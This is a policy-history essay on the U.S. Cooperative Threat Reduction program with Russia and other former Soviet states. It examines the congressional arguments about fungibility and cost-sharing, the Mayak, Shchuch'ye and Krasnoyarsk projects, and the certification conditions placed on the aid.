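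It is harder to tell whether American help with the plutonium store at Mayak freed Russian money. Russian officials called storage space and containers their highest priority for American help, yet the Defense Department found in 1994 that Russia's atomic energy ministry had no budget for the building. The department said it would drop the project unless Russia budgeted for it. Such a demand makes aid less likely to free money, because the recipient has to spend its own money to get the help. But some American agencies believed that Russia already had enough space in its military's nuclear stores. If so, the new building might have freed no money and still added little security.

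The argument that aid freed money for new weapons was very weak in Ukraine's case. Ukraine lacked Russia's equipment and experience, and the United States planned to cover more than 70 percent of the estimated cost of dismantling Ukraine's missiles and silos. Ukrainian officials said they could not continue without the help. Solomon could accept all of this because his amendment did not affect the money for Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

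His claim to the House that Russia had not destroyed "one single warhead" was weaker. In the GAO report he had quoted, Russian officials estimated that they were dismantling 2,000 to 3,000 nuclear weapons a year. His claim was closer to the truth about the American program, which had not led to the verified dismantling of any warhead. Russia had refused American help with dismantling warheads and was paying for the work itself. American aid therefore freed no Russian money there, but the refusal also showed that Russia would pay for at least some disarmament when it wanted to.

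This makes the restrictions that Congress was adding at the time look rather odd. The "core" work that Spence wanted to protect most clearly counted as defense, but it was also the work that the Russian government was most likely to have paid for anyway. Limiting the program to such projects made it easier to defend against the charge that it was foreign aid, but more open to the charge that it freed money for new weapons.

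### A shrinking Russian budget

Hamilton told the House that the debate had ignored the collapse of Russia's defense budget. It had fallen by 20 percent in the past year, to 45 percent of its 1992 level and less than a fifth of the Soviet peak of 1988.

His figures make it more believable that Russia would have skipped some of the dismantling without the help, and they suggest that any Russian buildup was smaller than the talk of one implied. But they do not show that the help freed no money for new weapons. Spending on new weapons might have fallen even faster without it, and savings are worth most to a government that is short of money. Gilman, on the other side of the debate, made a similar point when he noted that Russia was modernizing despite the "relative paucity of funds" for its military. Hamilton also said that Russia itself was contributing to the dismantling. He meant this as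 a defense of the program, but it implies that Russia was spending money that American help could replace.

The yearly sums better show how large the problem could have been. Solomon put the American allotment for Russia at $200 million and said that Russia had found $5 billion for the war in Chechnya and $2 billion for new submarines. He gave no source for these figures, but as a critic of the program he was unlikely to choose ones that favored it. By his numbers, a year's help equaled 4 percent of the cost of the war, or about 3 percent of the cost of the war and the submarines together.

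The amount that had reached Russia was smaller. By March 1995, a few months into the war in Chechnya, the work done under the program to eliminate strategic arms in Russia was worth about $56 million. If Russia had saved that whole amount and spent it on the war, the money would have covered roughly 1 percent of Solomon's figure for the war.

Solomon used his comparison to argue that a government with billions for a war could find $200 million for dismantling. That is a sensible argument about what Russia could afford, but the more money Russia had for other things, the less American help affected its spending on them. The help might still have mattered if it had saved a particular weapons project in a lean year, but no member produced evidence that it had.

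The objection grew stronger once Russia recovered. In January 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, at his confirmation as secretary of defense, said that Russia should not ask for more dismantling money while it went on building new weapons. The Wall Street Journal's *Why Should We Underwrite Russian Rearmament?*, written by Gabriel Schoenfeld during Dmitry Medvedev's presidency, made the same case with newer figures. Russia's defense budget had nearly quadrupled between 2001 and 2007 and was still rising by 20 to 30 percent a year, and Medvedev had announced a "comprehensive rearmament". Schoenfeld thought the help had been prudent in the 1990s, when Moscow lacked the money to secure its weapons. He argued that Moscow could now afford the work and would have to do it, because Russia had an even greater interest than the United States in keeping Russian nuclear weapons safe.

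This case is stronger than the one the House heard in 1996 because it gives a reason why Russia would have paid, as well as evidence that it could. It is less convincing for work that mattered more to Americans than to the Russian government, such as destroying chemical weapons. A richer Russia was also more likely to have paid for the work without help, but any money the help freed was a much smaller part of its budget.

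### The SS-27 and Yamantau Mountain

The critics most often cited two Russian projects. One was a new intercontinental missile that Hunter called the SS-27, an improved version of the SS-25. The other was a huge underground complex at Yamantau Mountain in the Urals. Hunter said that it was larger than the District of Columbia and that Russia could use it to keep making weapons after a nuclear attack. Solomon described it as a command bunker. Spence said Russia was spending billions on it, while Solomon said Russia was spending "who knows how much".

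These projects showed that Russia had money for nuclear forces and chose to spend it on them, but not that American help had paid for any of the projects. To make that case, the critics needed some reason to think that the missile or the bunker would have been smaller, later or abandoned if Russia had covered all of its own dismantling costs.

The same evidence can also support continuing the help. Russia kept building missiles while its defense budget collapsed, which showed that they were its priority. If it had needed to find another $200 million, it might well have cut the dismantling before cutting the SS-27. Ending the help would then have left the new missiles on schedule and more of the old ones in their silos. Supporters of the program made this argument for years, and it is probably the best reply to Hyde. It is less persuasive for the START I cuts, which Russia was making before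 the equipment came.

Dellums defended Russia's modernization itself. He pointed out that the United States was modernizing its own weapons for safety and reliability, and said he assumed Russia was doing the same. He added that treaties limited what both countries could build. He also told Hyde that the new Russian missile was sea-based. If he meant the SS-27, he was wrong, because it is a land-based missile like the SS-25 before it.

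John Spratt of South Carolina had a stronger argument based on the treaties. He told the House that the 32 SS-18s destroyed so far could carry 320 warheads. START II would ban land-based missiles with more than one warhead, so a missile that replaced an SS-18 would carry one warhead instead of ten. Even if American help had paid for every replacement, the United States would have faced fewer warheads. But Russia had not ratified START II, and Hunter could reasonably worry that the new missiles' accuracy and ability to survive an attack mattered as much as their number. Schoenfeld later accepted that Russia's arsenal as a whole was not expected to grow, but objected that it was becoming more effective.

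Near the end of the debate, Dellums gave Solomon a different answer. If the Russians were "bad guys", he said, theirs were the weapons Americans should want to dismantle. This is a good reply to the idea that Russia did not deserve help, but it does not answer Hoke's point, because a hostile government is also the one most likely to spend its savings on weapons.

### Payments to weapons scientists and factories

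The program might also have helped Russia's weapons makers more directly, because some of its projects paid people and companies that were still working on weapons.

GAO found in 1994 that three of the first four Russian enterprises chosen for defense conversion were to remain state-owned, and that the parent companies would keep making some military equipment. It warned that profits and technology from the new civilian ventures could flow back to the parents. In one project, the Pentagon gave an American firm $4.1 million, and the firm passed $938,000 to GosNIIAS, a state-owned aviation enterprise, to start work on an air traffic control system for the Russian Far East. The sums were small, but any profits could go to GosNIIAS as new income, so the concern did not depend on what Russia would otherwise have spent.

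The grants to scientists caused a longer dispute. GAO told Congress in 2003 that the collapse of the Soviet Union had left 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists without full-time work. In its first year or so, the Moscow science center approved 130 projects involving 8,200 scientists and engineers, at least 1,000 of whom were core experts on weapons of mass destruction or missiles. The Pentagon often described the recipients as "former" weapons scientists.

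In 1995 GAO reported that many of the scientists the center supported might still be doing weapons work. After reviewing about a tenth of the projects, it found that scientists could keep their jobs at weapons institutes, and that some spent as little as 10 percent of their time on the center's projects. They were free to work on Russian weapons the rest of the time. The center banned the use of its own funds for weapons work and paid the scientists directly so that their institutes could not take the money. But neither the center nor the American government could monitor what the scientists did outside its projects.

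Critics concluded that the United States was supporting Russian weapons programs. The State Department answered that the grants were meant to supplement scientists' pay, not replace their jobs, so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Officials at the center doubted that most of the scientists were doing much other work, and said the scientists stayed with their institutes to keep social benefits that the center did not offer.

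The State Department was right about the purpose of the grants. A grant has served that purpose if a bomb designer never works for Iran or Libya, even if the designer spends part of the week on Russian weapons. GAO's auditors thought that the Moscow center had made a good start and that its grants helped recipients get by, though the auditors could not easily tell how many recipients would have left Russia without the grants. That verdict is milder than the one described by the Congressional Research Service, which says GAO took its finding to mean that the centers had failed to redirect the scientists.

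The department was less convincing when it said it could be sure that the grants did not support work at weapons institutes. It could trace its own money, but not how that money affected the institute. Many of these scientists were not receiving regular pay. If an institute would have paid a scientist anyway, a grant might let it pay him less and spend the difference elsewhere. If the institute could not have paid him, the grant freed no money, but it may have kept an experienced designer at a Russian weapons laboratory when he would otherwise have left for a bank or a trading company. That would still have helped Russia's weapons program. Anyone who thought the greater danger was the same designer moving to Tehran could still consider the grant worthwhile.

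## Whether Russia should have paid for the work itself

The fungibility argument, that aid frees Russian money for new missiles, fails wherever Russia would never have spent its own money on a project. But even then, Russia had promised to get rid of many of these weapons, and a state arguably should not be paid to keep its promises.

Hunter came close to this view in the House debate of May 1996. According to the Congressional Record, he said that every reduction the program's defenders were praising was due to START I, which both countries had signed. Americans were paying for their cuts in dollars, and he took the treaty to mean that Russians would pay for theirs in rubles. "We never agreed that we would pay the Russians," he said.

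The reasoning is that START I was an exchange. The United States had already given its own cuts in return for Russia's, so if it also covered Russia's costs, it would be giving more for the same cuts. This holds even if Russia would otherwise have broken the treaty. American money would then pay to destroy missiles that might have stayed in their silos, but the United States would still be paying for something Russia already owed it.

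Hunter then weakened his own case with an example in which two neighbors agree to disarm and one asks the other for a little extra money to do it. He cast himself and Dellums as the neighbors and called this "a good deal". In his view it became a bad deal only if the neighbor used the freed money to build new weapons. His complaint was therefore about fungibility, and he did not object in principle to paying for disarmament that Russia had promised. The House National Security Committee stressed the treaty more. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee's report on the fiscal 1999 defense bill expressed concern about whether Russia was willing to eliminate weapons without American help, although START I required Russia to do so.

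GAO concluded in 1994 that Russia could make its START I cuts without American help. The Clinton administration did not dispute critics who said that Russia probably had the resources to comply, but answered that the help made the cuts faster and safer. David Skaggs of Colorado told the House that the program was putting Russia ahead of the treaty's schedule. The administration's reply is good in principle, because the treaty required Russia only to reach certain limits by certain dates. But it justifies paying only for the extra speed and safety, and the Pentagon had no baseline for measuring either.

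Russia's treaty obligations also varied by project. It had to make the START I cuts, and when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it agreed to destroy its chemical weapons by 2007, or by 2012 with an extension. No treaty required it to build a store for plutonium.

### Whether payment teaches a state to wait

Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care over a cost because they expect someone else to cover it. In disarmament, the worry is that a state will put off paying for its own obligations if it thinks a foreign government will pay instead.

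Suppose a job costs 100 and is worth 120 to the state that has to do it. If the state expects no help, it pays and comes out 20 ahead. If it expects a donor to pay for all of it, it does better to wait, and the donor spends 100 on work the state would otherwise have paid for. Now suppose the job is worth only 30 to the state. It will not spend 100 whether or not it expects help, so the donor's offer is not the reason it doesn't pay. The two states look the same from outside, because neither has a budget for the work and both ask for help.

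Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan show how hard it is to tell which kind of state a donor faces. In 1992 all three agreed to send the nuclear weapons on their territory to Russia. Each then questioned that commitment and complained about the cost of eliminating missiles and bases. The Clinton administration promised to help with the costs if they recommitted, and they did. Supporters counted this as a success. A critic could answer that the three governments had learned they could get money by reopening a promise. Both descriptions fit, but the lesson mattered less for these states than it would for Russia, because a state that has given up its last warhead cannot make the same demand again, while Russia still had many weapons and many projects to negotiate.

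### How a cost-sharing condition works

A donor can protect itself by insisting that the recipient pay part of the bill. Let C stand for the cost of the job, V for what the job is worth to the recipient, D for what it is worth to the donor, and S for the recipient's share. The recipient should accept any share up to V if it has the cash. The donor should be willing to pay the rest as long as the rest is no more than D. A bargain is therefore possible when

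C − D ≤ S ≤ V

If the job costs 100 and is worth 30 to the recipient, the donor can get the recipient to pay 20. If the donor insists on 50, the recipient refuses and nobody does the work.

The formula's weak point is on its left side. When a donor fears a weapon so much that it would pay the entire cost of removing it, D is at least as large as C, and the lowest share it would accept from the recipient is zero. A recipient that knows this has little reason to offer more. Representative Joseph Kennedy of Massachusetts unintentionally described the problem in 1996, when he compared withholding the money to shooting off your own toes to look tough while someone else holds a gun to your head. Supporters thought this showed that Congress should not set conditions, but it also explains why Russia might not have believed a threat to stop paying.

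Congress and the Pentagon demanded contributions by capping the American share of a project, requiring Russia to spend a minimum sum each year, or leaving particular buildings and pipelines for Russia to provide. Congress usually enforced such terms by freezing the money. For fiscal 1998, for example, it barred spending on dismantling work related to START II until the secretary of defense certified that Russia had agreed to share the costs. Such a condition gives American negotiators a law to cite, but this one required only that Russia agree to share the costs, not that it pay. In 2000 GAO told Congress that a major question for all the assistance was whether Russia would ever pay its agreed share.

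### The plutonium store at Mayak

The Pentagon tried and failed to limit its share of the cost of the storage facility at Mayak. In 1996 it told congressional committees that it would pay no more than half, or about $275 million, but Russia had not agreed to that figure. In April 1998 Russian officials said that they could not contribute significant sums in the future and asked the United States to finish the project. GAO reported in April 1999 that Russia had budgeted only about $45 million for it through that year, less than 14 percent of the two countries' combined funding.

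The Pentagon chose to stay in the project and planned to pay about 90 percent of the cost of a smaller store, which would have one storage building instead of two and open in 2002 instead of 1999. The expected cost to the United States rose by half, to $413 million, even though the store would hold half as much, so the cost per container space tripled from $5,500 to about $16,500. GAO warned that the total could reach almost $1.3 billion if the Pentagon later added the second building and helped Russia prepare, pack and transport the plutonium.

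It is hard to say whether Russia was short of money or was waiting for the Americans to pay. Its economy was very weak, and a financial crisis began a few months after the request. But Russian officials also asked the United States to pay for a garage, a car wash, a bus station and an oversized heating plant. The Pentagon refused in 1998 to spend about $76 million on such items. When the Russians raised several of them again that November, it agreed only to pay for a fire station and to consider other ways of heating the site. The Pentagon could credibly refuse to pay for things like the car wash because the plutonium could be guarded without them.

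A later limit was easier to keep than the first because it did not depend on Russia paying half. Congress had blocked the fiscal 1998 money for Mayak until the two governments agreed on the total American cost and on measures to let Americans check how Russia used the building. In January 1999 Russia accepted a ceiling of $413 million for the single storage building. According to figures in the Congressional Research Service's 2012 review, American funding for design and construction totaled $402 million, below the ceiling.

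Separately, the Pentagon lacked assurances that the plutonium in the store was weapons-grade, that it came from dismantled warheads, and that Russia would not put it back into weapons. By early 1999 Russian negotiators had accepted measurements to show that the plutonium was weapons-grade. A draft agreement would have let American monitors inspect the store six times a year. Russia would also have pledged that, except in an emergency, it would not remove material without first assuring the United States that the material would not go into weapons.

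The negotiators could not agree on how to confirm that the plutonium came from warheads. Russia planned to reshape the metal parts before sending them to Mayak, which would hide much of the evidence that they had been inside a warhead. It refused to let Americans take measurements before the reshaping, partly because the information was sensitive and partly because the United States was not funding any work at the reshaping plant. The second reason gives supporters of American funding an argument for paying more, since the United States could gain access through funding that a treaty does not provide. The Pentagon planned to make such measurements a condition of any help with preparing the plutonium.

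Without those measurements, the United States could not tell whether it was helping Russia dismantle warheads or only store old stocks. The Pentagon replied that safe storage was the more important aim. That is reasonable, because a thief could make a bomb from plutonium from either source, and GAO accepted that the store could secure enough for more than 6,200 weapons. But GAO pointed out that, since 1992, the agreements on Mayak had described the site as a store for material from dismantled weapons. Congress made funding for a second building conditional on an agreement about checking the contents, and the two governments eventually dropped that building. Russia began loading the first one in July 2006, still without an agreement.

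### Nerve agent at Shchuch'ye

Russia stored about two million shells and warheads filled with nerve agent near the town of Shchuch'ye, in the Urals. They held roughly 14 percent of Russia's declared chemical stockpile by weight. The United States planned to pay the entire cost of a pilot destruction plant there, which it estimated at $750 million. Russia was to provide the gas and water lines, sewers, housing and railway, at a cost of almost $240 million.

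The House opposed the plant for several years. It removed the construction money from its fiscal 1998 bill, and a year later it tried to take $53.4 million from chemical weapons work and put more into destroying missiles. That year its committee called the chemical stockpile more of an environmental problem than a threat. If so, the case for making Russia pay was very strong, because Russia would be cleaning up its own land as well as meeting its treaty duty.

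Supporters of the plant answered that somebody might steal the weapons. Lugar recalled a Russian major showing him that an 85-millimeter chemical shell would fit in a briefcase, according to The Moscow Times' *Facility to Destroy Chemical Weapons Opens*. A shell that small is clearly a security risk as well as an environmental one. But better fences and alarms would also make it harder to steal, for much less money than the plant, and the House proposed spending American money on security at the storage sites instead. This position was coherent, since the United States would pay to prevent theft, which threatened Americans, and Russia would pay for the destruction it had promised. Its weakness was that Russia would have to guard the shells for as long as it put off destroying them.

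GAO's 1999 report gave the House more arguments against funding the plant. Construction was 18 months behind schedule, and the plant would not open until 2006. At 500 metric tons a year, it would finish in 2017, ten years after the treaty deadline, and would destroy only about 17 percent of Russia's nerve agent. The Pentagon had also justified the plant as a way to get the rest of the work started, since it would give Russia a proven design for four other depots. Plants there would cost more than $3 billion to build, and GAO thought Russia would be unwilling or unable to pay. Other countries had offered about $18 million in all, and some were waiting for Russia to show its commitment before they pledged anything.

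GAO suggested that Congress ask the Pentagon to name its sources of money for the other plants. The Pentagon objected that this would penalize the project and could scare off foreign donors. It also argued that Russia's economy might recover enough for Russia to pay. GAO dismissed the last point as speculation. Congress banned construction money for fiscal 2000 and 2001.

While the ban was in force, the Senate's armed services committee proposed paying for the plant on certain terms. Congress adopted a similar list when it allowed funding again for fiscal 2002. According to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006), the secretary of defense had to certify that:

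- Russia had given full and accurate information about the size of its stockpile;
- it was committing at least $25 million a year to destroying chemical weapons;
- it had a practical plan for destroying its nerve agents;
- it had passed a law to destroy all of them at a single site;
- it had agreed to destroy or convert two former production plants;
- other countries had shown a commitment to fund and build infrastructure for the site.

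The required payment of $25 million was small, about 3 percent of the pilot plant's estimated cost. The demands for information and foreign help were harder to meet. The Arms Control Association reports that the U.S. money stayed blocked for nine months in 2002, until Congress let the president waive the conditions.

Congress provided $50 million for fiscal 2002 and the same amount for 2003. The administration had wanted $133.6 million for 2003, but the House argued that Russia did not yet seem committed enough to justify it. For fiscal 2004 the administration asked for $200.3 million. The House proposed a matching rule limiting the American contribution to twice what others gave, but the conference committee rejected the rule and approved the full request. Even without the rule, six other countries had contributed $69 million by December 2003.

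Russia's own spending rose even faster. It spent about $16 million on destroying chemical weapons in 2000 and almost $400 million in 2005, and it planned to spend more than $640 million in 2006. The Pentagon's guess about a recovery turned out to be right. The increase is also evidence against the simplest version of the moral hazard argument, because Russia began paying much more in the same years that American funding returned and grew. Critics could reply that the ban and the conditions had pushed Russia into paying. GAO did find that delays at Shchuch'ye, partly caused by the funding restrictions, had led Russia to start destroying weapons elsewhere, though with German help rather than entirely on its own.

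Russia's share of the funding at Shchuch'ye stayed small. Between fiscal 2000 and the spring of 2006 it budgeted about $144 million for the site, including a second destruction building, utilities, roads and schools. The United States had committed $1.039 billion, so Russia's share was about 12 percent of the two countries' total, close to its share at Mayak. Canada, Britain and others also helped pay for the second building and the infrastructure. Russia faced a much larger share of the cost for the whole stockpile. It put the total at $5.6 billion, and foreign donors had committed just under $2 billion. Unless they gave more, Russia would have to pay about $3.6 billion, or nearly two thirds.

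Russia was therefore paying for much of the destruction its treaty required, but mostly at sites where the United States was not paying. That may have been moral hazard on a small scale. Pentagon officials complained that most of Russia's new technical demands at Shchuch'ye were attempts to shift cost and risk to the United States. But Russia could also meet its treaty targets sooner by destroying larger munitions first, which gave it another reason to spend its money elsewhere.

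The ban on funding also delayed the start of construction from March 2001 to March 2003. Later delays had other causes. One major Russian subcontractor went bankrupt after an executive embezzled millions of dollars, and another asked for $310 million for work that the Pentagon had budgeted at $71 million.

The plant began operating in March 2009 and had destroyed more than 2,365 metric tons of nerve agent by September 2011, over two fifths of the depot's stock. That was nearly twice the pace possible with the pilot plant alone, but still too slow to meet the extended deadline of April 2012. The Pentagon had announced in 2006 that the United States would miss the same deadline for its own stockpile, so the missed deadline does not show that Russia was shirking. Shchuch'ye served its narrower purpose of destroying the shells in the nearby depot. It did much less to get the rest of Russia's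 program started, because Russia had finished work at one site and started at another more than three years before the plant opened.

### The rocket-fuel plant

The most embarrassing failure happened because Russia found a use for fuel it had asked the United States to help destroy. The fuel was heptyl, a liquid propellant from Russia's long-range missiles, and Russia had 30,000 metric tons to dispose of. In 1995 the Pentagon hired the American company Thiokol to build a plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that would turn the heptyl into industrial solvent. The Pentagon later agreed to pay for equipment and infrastructure that Russia had promised to finance. By January 2002, when the plant was ready for testing, the Pentagon had committed $94.4 million to it, including shipping and support. American officials learned only then that too little fuel was left to run the plant economically.

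Russia had used the fuel, heptyl, to launch 102 rockets between January 1995 and June 2002, David Steensma told Congress on behalf of the Pentagon's inspector general in *U.S.-Russian Cooperative Threat Reduction and Non-Proliferation Programs* (2003). The launches burned an estimated 12,500 metric tons, and engine tests may have used as much again. The Pentagon had some warning. In December 1992, Russian officials mentioned plans to use missile fuel for space launches, though they expected to need only 3,000 tons. In September 1993, the United States signed an agreement that let Russia sell satellite launches to foreign customers. Yet the Pentagon's yearly project plans did not list other uses of the fuel as a risk.

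Russia's space agency said that its situation had been changing constantly and that it could not have kept the Americans properly informed without harming its plans for eliminating missiles, which would have given the plant enough work. This is a weak excuse for years of silence, but Russia had not broken its agreement, which neither required it to supply any fuel nor set a penalty for failing to do so.

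The plant is a better example of a recipient with little of its own money at stake than of a state waiting for help. Russia got rid of much of the fuel itself and earned money from some of the launches. If it had owed a third of the construction cost, it would have had a strong reason to tell the Americans to stop building. In February 2003 the Pentagon approved taking the plant apart and salvaging what it could.

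Hunter, who had wanted to pressure the Russians in 1996, said that the Pentagon should have known Russia would not use the plant. He added a requirement to the fiscal 2004 defense authorization bill that American managers work on site at the program's projects and make sure the projects met their stated objectives. Such managers might well have caught misuse of equipment, which earlier inspections had found but not fully investigated. But they probably would not have saved the fuel plant, because the missing fuel had been in Russian military tank farms, where Americans had no right to check the stocks. A manager at Krasnoyarsk would have seen only a plant nearly ready to run.

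The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) recommended that future agreements oblige Russia to hand over the weapons or materials, give Americans enough access to check on them, and include remedies if Russia failed to perform. The Pentagon said that Russian agencies had agreed to a legal commitment to use American help for its intended purpose, but it thought remedies might not be good policy. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) found that the Pentagon had managed the program better since 2003, after the fuel plant and another failed project in Russia had together cost almost $200 million.

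## Certification conditions and the attempts to tighten them

Besides its terms for the Mayak and Shchuch'ye projects, Congress set conditions for the whole program. Before the United States could help a state destroy weapons, the president had to certify that that state's government was committed to six things. Critics thought these conditions were far too easy to meet, and in 1995 and 1996 the House voted on much harder ones.

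### The six conditions

In the 1991 law, the U.S. Congress required the president to certify that a recipient was committed to:

1. making a substantial investment of its own resources in dismantling or destroying its weapons;
2. giving up any military modernization beyond its legitimate defense needs, and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction that it destroyed;
3. keeping material and parts from destroyed nuclear weapons out of new ones;
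4. facilitating American verification of the destruction that the program carried out;
5. keeping to every arms control agreement that applied to it;
6. respecting international standards of human rights, including the rights of minorities.

The third and fourth conditions concerned the weapons that the United States was helping to destroy. The second and fifth covered the rest of the recipient's armed forces, and the sixth had nothing to do with weapons. The program therefore included some linkage from the start, in that assistance depended on the recipient's conduct in other matters. According to the Congressional Research Service, virtually all of the program's supporters and critics accepted some linkage. They disagreed about which activities to include and how high to set the standard.

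A 1993 law repeated the conditions and required a new certification every fiscal year. In January 1994 President Clinton delegated certification to the secretary of state, in a memorandum reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Authority for programs to facilitate cooperative threat reduction* (2004). The Pentagon could not use its main authority to run projects in a former Soviet republic until the secretary of state certified it. The White House budget director also had to determine that the spending counted as national defense.

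The law gave Congress no vote on a certification. Until 2002 the president had no general waiver, so he had to either certify that a recipient met all six conditions or stop the aid. An administration that valued the program therefore had a strong reason to read the conditions generously.

### What "committed to" allowed

The president had to certify only that a government was committed to complying with its treaties, not that it was complying. He could therefore rely on its leaders' stated intentions even if their conduct was doubtful. Solomon complained about this in the House debate of May 1996. "Well, either they are complying or they are not complying," he said, according to the Congressional Record.

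One argument for the softer wording was that in 1991 nobody knew which governments would inherit the weapons, and a new state could hardly have a record of compliance. Later, the United States and Russia often questioned each other's compliance, but supporters of the program argued that most of these disputes were too minor to justify stopping the work. If the rule had required perfect compliance, a small dispute could have halted the removal of missiles. The drawback of accepting promises was that a country could still be certified despite a large violation.

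The environmental group Bellona (2002) reported that the Clinton administration certified Russia every year. The administration's reasoning was weakest on biological weapons. It acknowledged that some Russian activities raised questions about the Biological Weapons Convention and about two agreements with the United States on chemical weapons. It still certified that Russia met the arms control condition, citing the extensive steps Russia had taken under START I and other treaties, and President Boris Yeltsin's public and private statements that he would resolve the outstanding questions.

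Critics answered that Yeltsin's statements were assurances, not actions. They had a good case, because Russia had already had time to act on one of its promises. A joint statement by Russia, the United States and Britain in September 1992 had called for visits to Russia's military biological sites. In early 1996 Congress was still asking the president to certify that the three governments had agreed on procedures and that the visits had taken place. Progress under START I was not enough to meet the condition, which covered all relevant agreements. But the law required only a commitment, and Yeltsin's statements were at least evidence of one.

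The condition on reusing nuclear material required Russia to be committed to keeping all the material from destroyed weapons out of new ones. The administration relied on Russia's agreement to sell the United States 500 metric tons of uranium from nuclear weapons, and on its request for help with a long-term store for plutonium. Russian officials said they had not needed such a store when they were putting old material into new weapons. Critics replied that 500 tons was a small part of the highly enriched uranium that the Soviet Union had made, and that the United States could not tell what was happening to the rest. The sale showed that Russia was giving up some material for good, but not that it was committed to keeping all the material from destroyed weapons out of new ones.

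The argument over modernization was mainly about the SS-27, a new single-warhead missile that the administration said no treaty prohibited. American negotiators had long wanted Moscow to replace its large multiple-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones. A missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two of its own, which gives both sides a reason to strike first. Russia would also have to scrap so many large missiles under START II that it could keep its forces at the permitted level only by building new ones. The administration considered the underground complex at Yamantau Mountain a misplaced priority during an economic crisis, but did not see it as a threat at the time.

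This was sensible policy and a reason to think the SS-27 might not exceed Russia's legitimate defense requirements, but that was only half of the condition. The law also required a commitment not to replace destroyed weapons of mass destruction, and the administration was justifying the SS-27 as a replacement. One could defend the certification by arguing that "weapons" meant the warheads and not the missiles. Otherwise, the condition conflicted with what American arms negotiators were trying to achieve.

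Critics also doubted the certification that Russia was investing its own resources in dismantling weapons, arguing that a state with money for new missiles could not be spending enough on removing old ones. The administration cited Russia's progress under START I. Its case was stronger here, because the law required a substantial investment, not everything Russia could afford, and Russia had eliminated hundreds of launchers before the first American equipment arrived.

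### Why Belarus lost its certification

The administration certified Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan every time through fiscal 1997. It withdrew Belarus's certification for fiscal 1998 because of a pattern of human rights abuses. The withdrawal showed that the conditions could have an effect, but the administration seems to have applied them unevenly. It had certified Russia under the same human rights condition while Russian troops were fighting in Chechnya, in what Gilman called a "brutal operation".

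The United States had much less to lose in Belarus than in Russia. The Pentagon had expected Belarus to give up its last nuclear weapons in 1996, and by May 2003 the program had planned only $68.8 million for the country, compared with almost $2.8 billion for Russia. The administration may have judged the two governments' abuses differently, but the contrast also fits a simpler explanation, that a donor finds it easier to enforce its conditions once it has most of what it wanted.

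### Dornan's amendment on biological weapons

In 1995 Representative Robert Dornan, a California Republican, proposed withholding the program's money until the president certified that Russia had no offensive biological weapons program, instead of relying on promises. The Moscow Times' *U.S. House Passes Provisional Russia Aid Cut* reported that the House approved his amendment by 244 to 180. Dornan cited press reports that such a program existed. He said his amendment would not halt the destruction of nuclear warheads and would only require an assurance about biological weapons.

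If the press reports were right, the president could not honestly give the assurance, and the money would stop. Opponents made this point, saying that Russia had been slow to close its Cold War programs and that the amendment would cut off aid that had helped remove 2,800 warheads from missiles. The conferees' summary of the House provision lists no exception for Ukraine or Kazakhstan, which had no control over Russian biology laboratories.

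The Senate's milder bill held back $50 million until the president certified that Russia was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention. The two chambers settled on a similar limit, according to the U.S. Congress' *Conference Report on the FY96 National Defense Authorization Act* (1996). Of the $300 million for the program, they froze $60 million, all of it from the $73 million set aside for planning and designing a chemical weapons destruction plant in Russia.

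The U.S. Congress' *FY96 National Defense Authorization Act* (1996) gave the president two ways to release the $60 million. He could certify that Russia was complying with the convention, that the three governments had agreed on procedures for visits, and that American and British officials had visited Russia's four declared military biological sites. Or he could certify that he was unable to make that certification, in which case he could spend the money on eliminating missiles and nuclear bases in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, but not on the Russian plant.

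Dornan complained a year later that the "star chamber of the Senate conference" had gutted his amendment, and very little of the threatened cutoff did remain. Yet the compromise fixed a fault in the older conditions, because a president could now tell Congress that Russia was violating a treaty without shutting down the program. Its weakness was that if Russia failed the test on biological weapons, the penalty would freeze some American help with destroying Russia's chemical weapons, which the United States also wanted destroyed.

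The conferees also tried to make "committed to" mean more. The new law required the president to attach a statement to each certification saying whether the recipient was "in fact" carrying out each of the six conditions. The conferees overstated this requirement in their summary, describing it as a finding that each recipient was observing the criteria. Under the law itself, a president could report that Russia was committed to a treaty but was violating it, and the funding would continue. Even so, members of Congress would have an official statement of whether each recipient was complying, which the certification alone did not provide.

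In their explanation of the bill, the conferees added a warning about another treaty, on conventional forces in Europe. Russia had said it would exceed the treaty's limits on military equipment in its northern and southern border zones because of instability to its south. The conferees wrote that the president could certify Russia's commitment to arms control only if Russia accepted a NATO-backed plan for these zones and made progress removing the extra equipment by May 1996. They also expected promised cuts elsewhere and additional checks. Because this interpretation was not part of the law's text, the administration could disregard it, though with some political damage.

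### Solomon's ten conditions

Solomon's amendment of May 1996 was much broader. It blocked new spending in Russia and Belarus, even of money left unspent from earlier years, until the president certified ten statements about Russia's conduct. The table groups these statements by subject. The last column gives a rough judgment of what American intelligence and inspectors could have established at the time.

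| Condition | Subject | Could a president verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia complies with all arms control agreements | The weapons being secured, and others | For missiles and silos, largely; for biological weapons, hardly |
| It is not developing offensive chemical or biological weapons | Other weapons | Hardly |
| It has stopped all construction and operations at Yamantau Mountain | Other weapons | Construction, perhaps; work underground, hardly |
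| It is not modernizing its nuclear arsenal | Other weapons | Yes for new missiles, which it was testing |
| It is not supplying Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria, Cuba or sponsors of terrorism with goods or technology that could help them acquire advanced weapons | Other weapons | Open sales, yes; secret ones, hardly |
| It has ceased offensive operations in Chechnya | Foreign policy and wars | Largely |
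| It is withdrawing its troops from Moldova and not helping armed forces in the breakaway region of Transdniestria | Foreign policy and wars | The withdrawal, yes; secret help, hardly |
| Its troops in Kaliningrad respect the territory of Lithuania and other neighbors | Foreign policy and wars | Largely |
| Its activities in other former Soviet states are not an attempt to reduce their independence | Foreign policy and wars | No, because the question is about intentions |
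| It gives Cuba no intelligence and no help with the listening station at Lourdes | Foreign policy and wars | Help at the station, perhaps; intelligence, no |

Only the first condition concerned the weapons the program was securing, and only as part of a much wider demand. None depended on whether Russia was guarding its warheads well, using American equipment properly or letting inspectors in. Belarus also stood to lose its money, although all ten conditions were about Russia and Belarus could do nothing to meet them.

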